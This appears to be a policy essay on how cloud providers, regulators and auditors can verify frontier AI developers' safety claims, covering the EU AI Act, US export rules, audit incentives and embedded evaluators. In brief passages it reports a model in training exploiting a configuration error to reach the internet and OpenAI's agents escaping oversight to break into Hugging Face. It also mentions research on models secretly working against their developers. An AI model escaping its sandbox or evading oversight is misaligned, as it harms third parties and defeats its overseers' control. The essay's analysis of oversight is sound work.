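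Most of these duties concern high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, credit-scoring tools and safety components of regulated products. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as Claude.

| Role | What it must verify | What it must do if something is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Importer of a high-risk system | The developer completed the required assessment, wrote the technical documentation, attached the CE mark and declaration of conformity, and appointed a representative | Keep the system off the market, and alert the authorities if it presents a risk |
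| Distributor of a high-risk system | The CE mark, declaration and instructions are present, and the developer and importer have identified themselves | Withhold the system from sale |
| Representative for a high-risk system | The declaration and documentation exist and the developer completed the assessment | End the arrangement and inform the authorities |
| Representative for a general-purpose model | The documentation exists and the developer has met its duties under the Act | End the arrangement and inform the EU's AI Office |

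An importer or distributor can do nearly all of this by reading documents, and neither has to run the system or repeat a test. The representative for a general-purpose model has the broadest duty, because developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. But the Act does not require the representative to be independent, so a developer can appoint its own European subsidiary.

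A cloud that sells access to Claude is probably neither an importer nor a distributor under the Act. Both definitions refer to AI systems, and the Act treats a model as a component that becomes part of a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. The cloud's status could differ if a software company sold a finished hiring tool through the cloud's marketplace. The Act doesn't mention cloud marketplaces, so that may depend largely on whether the cloud sells the tool itself or only hosts the software company's offer.

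A cloud company also takes on the developer's duties if it puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market or substantially modifies one. Under the European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models, a company normally becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Microsoft's framework for its frontier models uses the same fraction.

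The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. In July 2026, the EU postponed the checks on high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. After those dates, importers and distributors that neglect their checks could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a cloud company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be €3 billion. That is more than enough to make checking worthwhile, but the company would mainly be checking documents.

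### From foreign hackers to remote access

The main American duties concern customers' identities and began as a response to hacking. In Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, President Trump told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and keep records about them (Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues, 2021, *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)*).

In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that also implemented parts of President Biden's order on AI, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm Blank Rome describes three parts of the rule. American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have to run a written identification programme. Commerce could restrict particular foreign customers. And the reports that Biden's order required on foreign customers'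 training would cover large models that could help in cyberattacks.

The reporting duty came closest to a check on models, but a provider could have met it without testing a model, and it exempted American developers. Commerce has apparently not finished the rule, since Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no step after the consultation closed in April 2024.

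The rental gap that Egan and Heim wanted to close also remained open. It existed because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export. BIS confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate such rentals. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that the bill still needed the Senate's approval.

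BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed the agency to consider licences for sending Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The buyer must check its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and the applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places. An outside laboratory with no financial interest in any party to the sale must also test samples from each shipment, but it measures the chips' speed and memory, not the safety of any model. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, sceptics doubted the buyers' security promises because some likely buyers had links to the Chinese military.

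The broader remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on American technology. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

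The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an H100:

- 990 trillion operations a second × 16 bits = about 15,800 units
- 12 million ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips

At the speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low.

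A supplier can't avoid the rule by remaining ignorant. BIS expects it to obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns those customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if a data centre refuses to provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. The rule also extends beyond the direct customer, so a Malaysian company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company can trigger it.

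The duty continues after delivery. A data centre that later takes on a restricted customer may need a licence for chips it already has. Centres that served such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. WilmerHale questions whether existing law gives BIS the authority for all of this, since BIS had supported the bill that would grant it.

None of these checks establishes whether a model is safe. Under this rule, a Chinese developer would trigger the licence requirement by renting about 760 chips, while an American developer could rent 100,000 without a licence, regardless of how either had tested its models. What the customer's software does matters in one case, because the rule exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, but these systems don't have to pass a test to qualify. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule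 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS also removed an unenforced control on exporting model weights, which had been part of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule.

The American rules still show that a legal duty can make suppliers investigate. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that Nvidia is creating posts for a chief compliance officer, who will report to Jensen Huang and the board, and a vice president to oversee national security risk assessments. Nvidia is also implementing the remote-access rule and supports legislation to confirm BIS's authority. The rule was not its only motive, because it was also facing questions in Congress about smuggling. But no law requires Nvidia to check its customers' safety claims, and it has made no similar investment in doing so.

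### Investors, suppliers and rivals

Several intermediaries own parts of the developers they would be checking. The table lists their stakes and the investments they agreed to make, which they may not have paid in full. Later funding rounds may have changed the percentages.

| Company | Investments in frontier developers | What it sells them | Its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $13 billion in Anthropic; up to $50 billion agreed for OpenAI in February 2026 | Computing and its own chips | Nova |
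| Google | $10 billion agreed for Anthropic in April 2026, and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic meets targets, on top of earlier investments | Computing and its own chips | Gemini |
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, then worth about $135 billion; up to $5 billion agreed for Anthropic in November 2025 | Computing | MAI |
| Nvidia | $30 billion agreed for OpenAI in February 2026; up to $10 billion agreed for Anthropic in November 2025 | Chips | Nemotron |

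An intermediary's sales to a developer can be larger than its investment in that developer. OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services in the deal that set Microsoft's stake in the company at 27%. When Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic, Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Azure computing that runs on Nvidia chips.

An intermediary with a large stake in a developer has more reason to look for faults. If an undiscovered fault eventually cut OpenAI's value by 1%, Microsoft's stake, at its October 2025 value, would lose $1.35 billion. If a test had a 10% chance of catching a false claim, as in the opening example, it would be worth $135 million to Microsoft, or 45 times its cost.

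The same stake gives an investor a reason not to publish the result. Microsoft would gain most if OpenAI quietly fixed the fault, and it could lose money if customers or a regulator heard about it first. An investor may therefore test diligently but tell the public little. Amazon did report its bypass of Fable 5 to the government despite its stake in Anthropic, so the conflict doesn't always lead to silence.

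Rivalry creates a different conflict. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell models that compete with those they host, which gives them a reason to find faults in other companies' products and perhaps to exaggerate them. They also lose less by removing a model than a host that sells only a few. If a model brings in $1 billion a year and 70% of its customers would switch to another in the same catalogue, removing it costs the cloud provider $300 million a year. Microsoft could compare Grok unfavourably with the other models it sold partly because a customer put off by the warning might well buy one of those.

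Nvidia has less reason to look for faults in any single developer's model. It sells chips to most of the competing developers, so if one loses sales, another may order more chips. A fault that frightened the public away from AI in general would hurt Nvidia much more. Its planned purchase of Hugging Face would also tie it to many developers it has not invested in.

Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Britain's competition authority were investigating how these relationships affect competition. An FTC staff report in January 2025 found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the cloud companies some consultation and control rights, and access to sensitive technical and business information. Those rights could help a cloud company verify a claim, but they also make it harder to describe the company as an outsider.

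BIS would not accept a chip-testing laboratory with a stake in the exporter. By the same standard, Amazon could not certify Claude and Microsoft could not certify GPT-5.5. They could still supply test results if someone without a stake could repeat some of the tests.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in western India measured how much it matters who pays the checker. In the state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to have a private auditor measure their pollution each year and report to the state regulator. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try another arrangement at about half of 473 plants, which they selected at random. Over two years, they made four changes at those plants:

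- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat a sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solids such as soot). The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors had invented or adjusted them. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also made fewer false reports under the new one, so incompetence can't explain most of the false reports.

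Plants with the reformed audits also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters. Because the researchers made the changes together, the experiment can't show exactly how much each change contributed.

The opening calculation left out the chance that the checker reports what it finds. Even if every violation the Gujarat auditors reported was real, they reported only about 12% of the true number (7 ÷ 59). If a cloud provider reported violations at the same rate, the test would be just as accurate. But its expected benefit, counting the whole $100 million loss to society, would fall from $10 million to about $1.2 million, less than the $3 million the test costs.

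Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, a cloud provider isn't usually paid by the developer to test its model, and it doesn't depend on audit fees. But the provider earns money from selling the model, and the developer can take its business to a competitor, as the plants in Gujarat could. Far more money is also involved. The Gujarat experiment can't show how often a cloud provider would hide a bad result, but it gives good reason not to rely on the provider's professional pride.

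Repeating a sample of the tests is the easiest part to copy. Amazon might test every new model on Bedrock, for example, while government testers repeated one test in ten without saying in advance which. The government testers would need the same version of the model, the prompts and the raw answers, and would have to allow for variation in the model's answers. Chimney emissions also vary, but testers can measure soot by an agreed method and compare the result with a legal limit. No such limit exists for a model's help with cyberattacks.

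Assigning checkers at random would be harder than in Gujarat, which had many auditors who could do the work. Only a few companies can host and test a frontier model, and most of them have stakes in one developer or another. Developers and cloud providers could at least pay for independent testers through a central fund, with contributions that did not depend on the results. Paying for accuracy would work where someone can later establish the right answer, such as whether a jailbreak succeeds. It would work badly for a forecast that a model couldn't help to make a biological weapon, because the forecast might be proved wrong only after someone had used the model to make one.

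### Agreeing on common conditions

If every cloud provider made the same justified demand for evidence, developers could not avoid it by switching providers. But competition law limits how providers may coordinate such a demand. An agreement among Amazon, Google and Microsoft to refuse any model that failed a test could look like a boycott, particularly if the model competed with their own.

A safety motive doesn't make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous buildings. Ten years later, in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, it held that makers of steel pipes were not immune from antitrust claims after they packed a standards meeting with new members to vote against allowing plastic pipes in a safety code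 for electrical wiring. Cloud providers that wrote a safety test to suit their own models, such as Gemini or Nova, would invite a similar complaint.

Companies can also break the law by agreeing to do too little. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. Cloud providers could similarly break the law if they set a shared minimum for safety testing and promised each other not to ask developers for more.

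Sharing the cost of a test carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on what to do about the result. The three cloud providers in the opening example could pay an independent laboratory $1 million each, receive the same report, and decide separately whether to sell the model. They would have to keep prices, customers and launch plans out of their discussions. In the United States, they could also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object.

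An independent body could turn the test into a standard. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors generally allow standards if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to adopt the standard, and everyone can use it on fair terms. Because adoption is voluntary, though, a cloud provider that ignored the standard could attract developers who wanted to avoid the test.

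A law that required every large cloud to ask for the same evidence would solve this problem without an agreement among competitors. Heim and colleagues argue for legal obligations of this kind on computing providers. They expect only a limited effect on competition, because the obligations would cover only a few providers, and only customers whose projects cost tens of millions of dollars or more. But Ansari cites an argument that capable open-weight models make checkpoints at cloud providers partly obsolete, because users can run the models without going through a small number of clouds.

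## When the developer certifies its own safety

Without a law requiring cloud providers to ask for outside evidence, they can list a model simply because its developer says it is safe. Kumari writes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that developers still do much of the safety testing themselves. Developers also decide whether the results are good enough.

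### How developers approve their own models

OpenAI described its approval process in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. A model moves from research to use by OpenAI's own staff, then to release to customers, and must pass a safety review before each move. During research, OpenAI mainly tries to contain the model in a sandbox. Once staff start using it, the model may have access to the internet, internal messages and the company's code, so OpenAI relies more on training it to behave well and monitoring what it does. After release, OpenAI also has to deal with misuse by the public.

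OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main policy on severe risks, senior management can approve or reject the advice. A board committee oversees the decision, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

Internal controls can still disrupt the developer's work. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI also built a "control room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

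OpenAI wants developers to write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard.

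Outsiders can struggle to find out even who does the assessments. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Anthropic approves its own models under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since version 3, released in February 2026, it has published Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans for better safeguards. Outside experts review the Risk Reports in some circumstances. Under earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether a model leads to a pause could therefore depend on Anthropic's rivals.

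Policies of this kind leave developers a lot of freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Seven of the 12 got zero for internal audit, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. The study came out before Anthropic's rewrite and measured what companies had promised, not what they did.

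### What the law accepts

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, largely lets developers certify their own safety but penalises some false statements. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) doesn't require outside evaluation, so a developer could apparently comply by reporting that there was none.

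SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. A cloud provider that relied on a false statement would have to seek a remedy under its contract or another law.

Legislators had considered stronger versions. One draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The maximum penalty was originally $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required independent audits every year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024.

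In the EU, developers of the most capable models can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. The Code also calls for independent evaluation, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer still writes the safety argument, but a regulator can demand documents and impose fines. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its existing practices fit both SB 53 and the Code.

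The written commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence go further. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state Attorney General's office alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint also notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face, a model hub.

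The title page of the complaint cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

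The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information and heavily summarised incident reports. A cloud provider with an ordinary commercial contract would probably find it even harder to get the records.

### How much a certificate is worth

Suppose that 80% of developers' safety claims are true. If every developer certifies its models, whether or not the claim is true, a cloud provider that sees a certificate should still put the probability at 80%. An added test is informative if false claims pass it less often than true ones. Here is the calculation for a test that passes 95% of true claims and 50% of false ones:

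- true claims that pass: 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76
- false claims that pass: 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10
- probability that a passing claim is true: 0.76 ÷ (0.76 + 0.10) = 88%

If the test passed only 10% of false claims, the probability would rise to 97%. A rejected claim could still be true, because both tests reject 5% of true claims. With the stricter test, about 18% of rejected claims would be true.

A certificate can have a similar effect without a test if developers are afraid to sign a false one. If half of the developers with false claims refused to sign, the probability that a certified claim was true would be 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.10), or 89%. A developer that cares only about money will refuse if:

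chance of being caught × penalty > gain from the false certificate

Suppose a false certificate lets a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year launch a month sooner, a gain of about $420 million based on the earlier example of a month's delay. The table compares that gain with the maximum penalties, assuming a 10% chance of getting caught. The SB 1047 figure assumes a $500 million training run because the bill tied fines to the cost of computing.

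| Penalty | Maximum | Expected cost at a 10% chance | Chance of being caught that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.1 million | None is high enough |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), first violation | $50 million | $5 million | None is high enough |
| EU AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover | $1.5 billion | $150 million | 28% |
| A court takes back the whole gain | $420 million | $42 million | 100% |
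| White House accord | None | None | None is high enough |

Under SB 53, the state would have to prove 420 separate violations to cancel the developer's gain. Taking back the profits, as California wants from OpenAI, is a larger penalty, but it can't deter a developer that has any chance of escaping the penalty. With a realistic chance of detection, only the EU's maximum fine could deter this developer, and regulators rarely impose the maximum.

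A developer that is caught might lose customers and staff, and injured people might sue it. If it has a valuable reputation, these consequences may matter much more than a $1 million fine. SB 53 also makes detection more likely by protecting employees who report serious dangers.

Intermediaries can make certificates more informative by making false ones easier to catch. If only hosts' tests could catch false claims, and each test had a 50% chance of catching one, hosts would have to test about 56% of launches to reach the 28% detection rate in the table.

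### Legal cover, contracts and companies that own the whole chain

A certificate may discourage these tests because, if a model causes harm, the host can argue that it reasonably relied on the developer's statement. In the previous section's example, a host that would bear $40 million of the loss from a false claim expected a benefit of $4 million from a $3 million test, before counting lost sales. If the certificate halved the host's share of the loss, the benefit would fall to $2 million and the host would no longer have a financial reason to test.

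American securities law limits a similar problem. An underwriter, the bank that sells a company's new shares, can be sued over false statements in the offering documents, but it can defend itself by showing that it reasonably investigated those statements. For figures that an independent accountant has certified, it only has to show that it had no reasonable ground to doubt them. A comparable rule for AI would let a host rely on an independent audit but not on the developer's own certificate.

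A certificate can also help a host by putting the developer's claims in writing, which the host could then add to its contract as a warranty. If a claim turned out to be false, the host could remove the model without the usual notice and recover its losses. It generally wouldn't have to prove that the developer lied, whereas under SB 53 a developer has a defence if its mistake was honest and reasonable. The warranty would have to be specific, such as a promise to test the released weights for cyberattack skills, because a developer can hardly break a promise that it "may consider" pausing.

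Neither benefit exists where one company owns the model, the cloud and the chips. Google is the main case, because it designs AI chips, runs its own data centres, trains Gemini, and sells it through its own cloud and apps. When Google approves a new Gemini model, no outside cloud provider has to rent it a cluster or agree to host the weights. A contract between Google's AI lab and its cloud division would add little protection, because the same shareholders would gain from the launch and pay the damages.

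Amazon has similar control over its Nova models. SpaceX owns xAI and its data centres, but it buys chips from Nvidia and sells Grok through other companies' clouds. Nvidia and those cloud companies can refuse future sales or listings, even if they learn little about xAI's own tests. For Google, the remaining checks are regulators, outside testers, and large customers that build Gemini into their products. A large customer could demand an audit before signing a contract, but it would have less information than a host that holds the weights.

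### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a well-documented case of a manufacturer helping to certify its own product. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets certain Boeing employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing by November 2016.

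The aircraft had a new system called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff responsible for pilot training about the system. The FAA let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Faulty sensor readings then triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

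Several of these failures could happen with AI models. Boeing changed the system after assessing an earlier version, just as a developer can test one snapshot of a model and release another. The people checking the aircraft worked for Boeing, which wanted to sell it. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House transportation committee later published, 39% of the employees who answered said they had experienced "undue pressure" in their certification work.

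Lion Air, an intermediary, also had doubts. In 2017, it considered giving its pilots simulator training for the new aircraft, but Boeing employees talked it out of the idea, according to messages that Boeing gave to Congress. The airline could have insisted, but the aircraft was certified and the manufacturer said the training was unnecessary. A cloud provider that wanted to run its own tests on a model could be in the same position if the developer had already certified it.

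An AI developer's certificate is weaker than Boeing's. The FAA had legal authority over the aircraft and chose which tasks to delegate, whereas most AI developers approve their models without a regulator's permission. Aviation rules also require that a catastrophic failure happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and AI safety has no such numerical limit. Finally, a plane crash is obvious, so investigators could connect two of them to MCAS within five months, but harm from a model can be much harder to trace.

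But the comparison can make self-certification look worse than it is. The FAA relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became far safer, and these employees knew the designs better than most government inspectors did. The 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when nobody protects these employees from their managers or gives regulators full information about late changes. Congress addressed both problems in 2020. It required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and banned manufacturers from interfering with their work.

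The case also weakens the argument that a large enough loss will keep companies honest. Boeing's agreement with prosecutors cost it more than $2.5 billion, and the company estimated the total cost of the grounding at about $20 billion. Boeing's managers could have avoided most of this by fixing MCAS before the aircraft entered service, but a penalty deters people only if they expect the failure that would lead to it.

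### Requiring an independent audit

Cloud providers could require an independent audit before listing a model, rather than trust the developer's certificate or repeat its tests. One audit could serve every host, and the auditor could read records that Anthropic, for example, might not want to show Google or Amazon, which sell competing models. Each host would need only the conclusions, the limits of the audit, and a hash identifying the audited weights.

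A host would also have to specify how thorough the audit should be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the developer provides and mainly assesses a particular system. The authors recommend this level for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more private information and covers risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
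- AAL-3 requires the auditor to take still less on trust. It isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the developer. This isn't feasible yet either.

Hosts can't currently buy an audit that is sure to expose a developer willing to lie. An AAL-2 audit could still catch a careless developer, or one whose employees disagree with its public claims. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A host's contract could do this by requiring a new review after the developer changes the weights or safeguards.

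California has begun to regulate AI auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of independent verification organisations to assess AI models and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Senator McNerney's office. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write minimum and stricter standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

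Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, but a cloud provider could require them to submit a report from a registered one. The provider would then not have to judge which auditors were competent. Developers would also find it harder to dismiss the requirement as a rival's attempt to obstruct them.

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). Illinois's version is SB 315. An audit that a developer commissions for one state could help hosts everywhere, because the developer usually sells the same model across the country. De Mooy notes that a federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would also introduce independent audits.

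The Carnegie report defends California's basic approach. Developers have most of the technical expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Singer and colleagues think this is better than writing detailed rules before anyone knows enough, or waiting until after a disaster. But they call the law only a first step and conclude that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and more information about serious incidents. Until the state has both, it can't do much of the verifying.

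### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, could provide some of the missing evidence. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that they examine how a company monitors and restricts its internal AI agents, and whether its models behave as intended. The work should be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to raise urgent concerns.

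Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such access in September 2026. Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations that would take part in a pilot:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
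- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Depending on the assignment, the evaluators can use unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, so they can learn much more than an outsider could by sending prompts to ChatGPT. METR will set its own priorities within the chosen run. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

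Critics say the access still falls well short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the American public broadcaster NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

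The restrictions can also limit what the public learns. Apollo can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That check would be the most useful one for a host that relies on OpenAI's certificate.

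Mowshowitz also reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired considered the terms a retreat from the September promise. They may hold a grudge, but they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and knew what outside evaluators needed.

### Capacity, access and payment

Requiring audits for every frontier model would quickly exhaust the supply of qualified people. Apollo's project will take six people four months, or two person-years, to examine four claims. If each of the 12 developers in Stelling and colleagues' study needed five such projects a year, the work would take 120 full-time specialists. A large accounting firm could find that many accountants, but few people can judge whether an AI model is hiding its intentions, and developers want to hire them too.

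The Carnegie report shows how small this field is. Since working on it, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and they don't discredit its conclusions. Strict cooling-off periods, which Brundage and colleagues want for auditors, would make qualified people even harder to find.

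Hosts could ease the shortage of auditors by requiring audits only for the most capable models and asking auditors to focus on claims that hosts can't check themselves. For example, a cloud provider can test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but only someone with inside access can find out whether the developer left failed tests out of its report.

An auditor's access is harder for a host to fix, because the developer controls its own records. Anthropic could reasonably refuse to let an auditor copy its weights or training methods, and an auditor with access to several developers would be an attractive target for spies. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality agreements. A host could require the audit report to list any requests the developer had refused. The host could then decide whether the gaps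 justified delaying the listing.

Who pays the auditor may be the most important problem. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors whom the plants chose and paid reported only about 12% as many violations as independent measurements found. If AI auditors did the same, they would pass about 88% of false claims. If 80% of claims were true and auditors passed 95% of the true ones, a clean audit would raise the probability that a claim was true only from 80% to 81%.

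A developer might also try to buy a potential auditor. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Even if Goodfire does excellent work for OpenAI's researchers, a host would have reason to prefer an auditor that the developer hadn't tried to buy.

A cloud provider could adapt two of the Gujarat reforms by collecting a fixed audit fee from every frontier developer in its catalogue and choosing each developer's auditor at random from California's new registry. The provider would have to exclude any auditor in which it or the developer had a financial interest.
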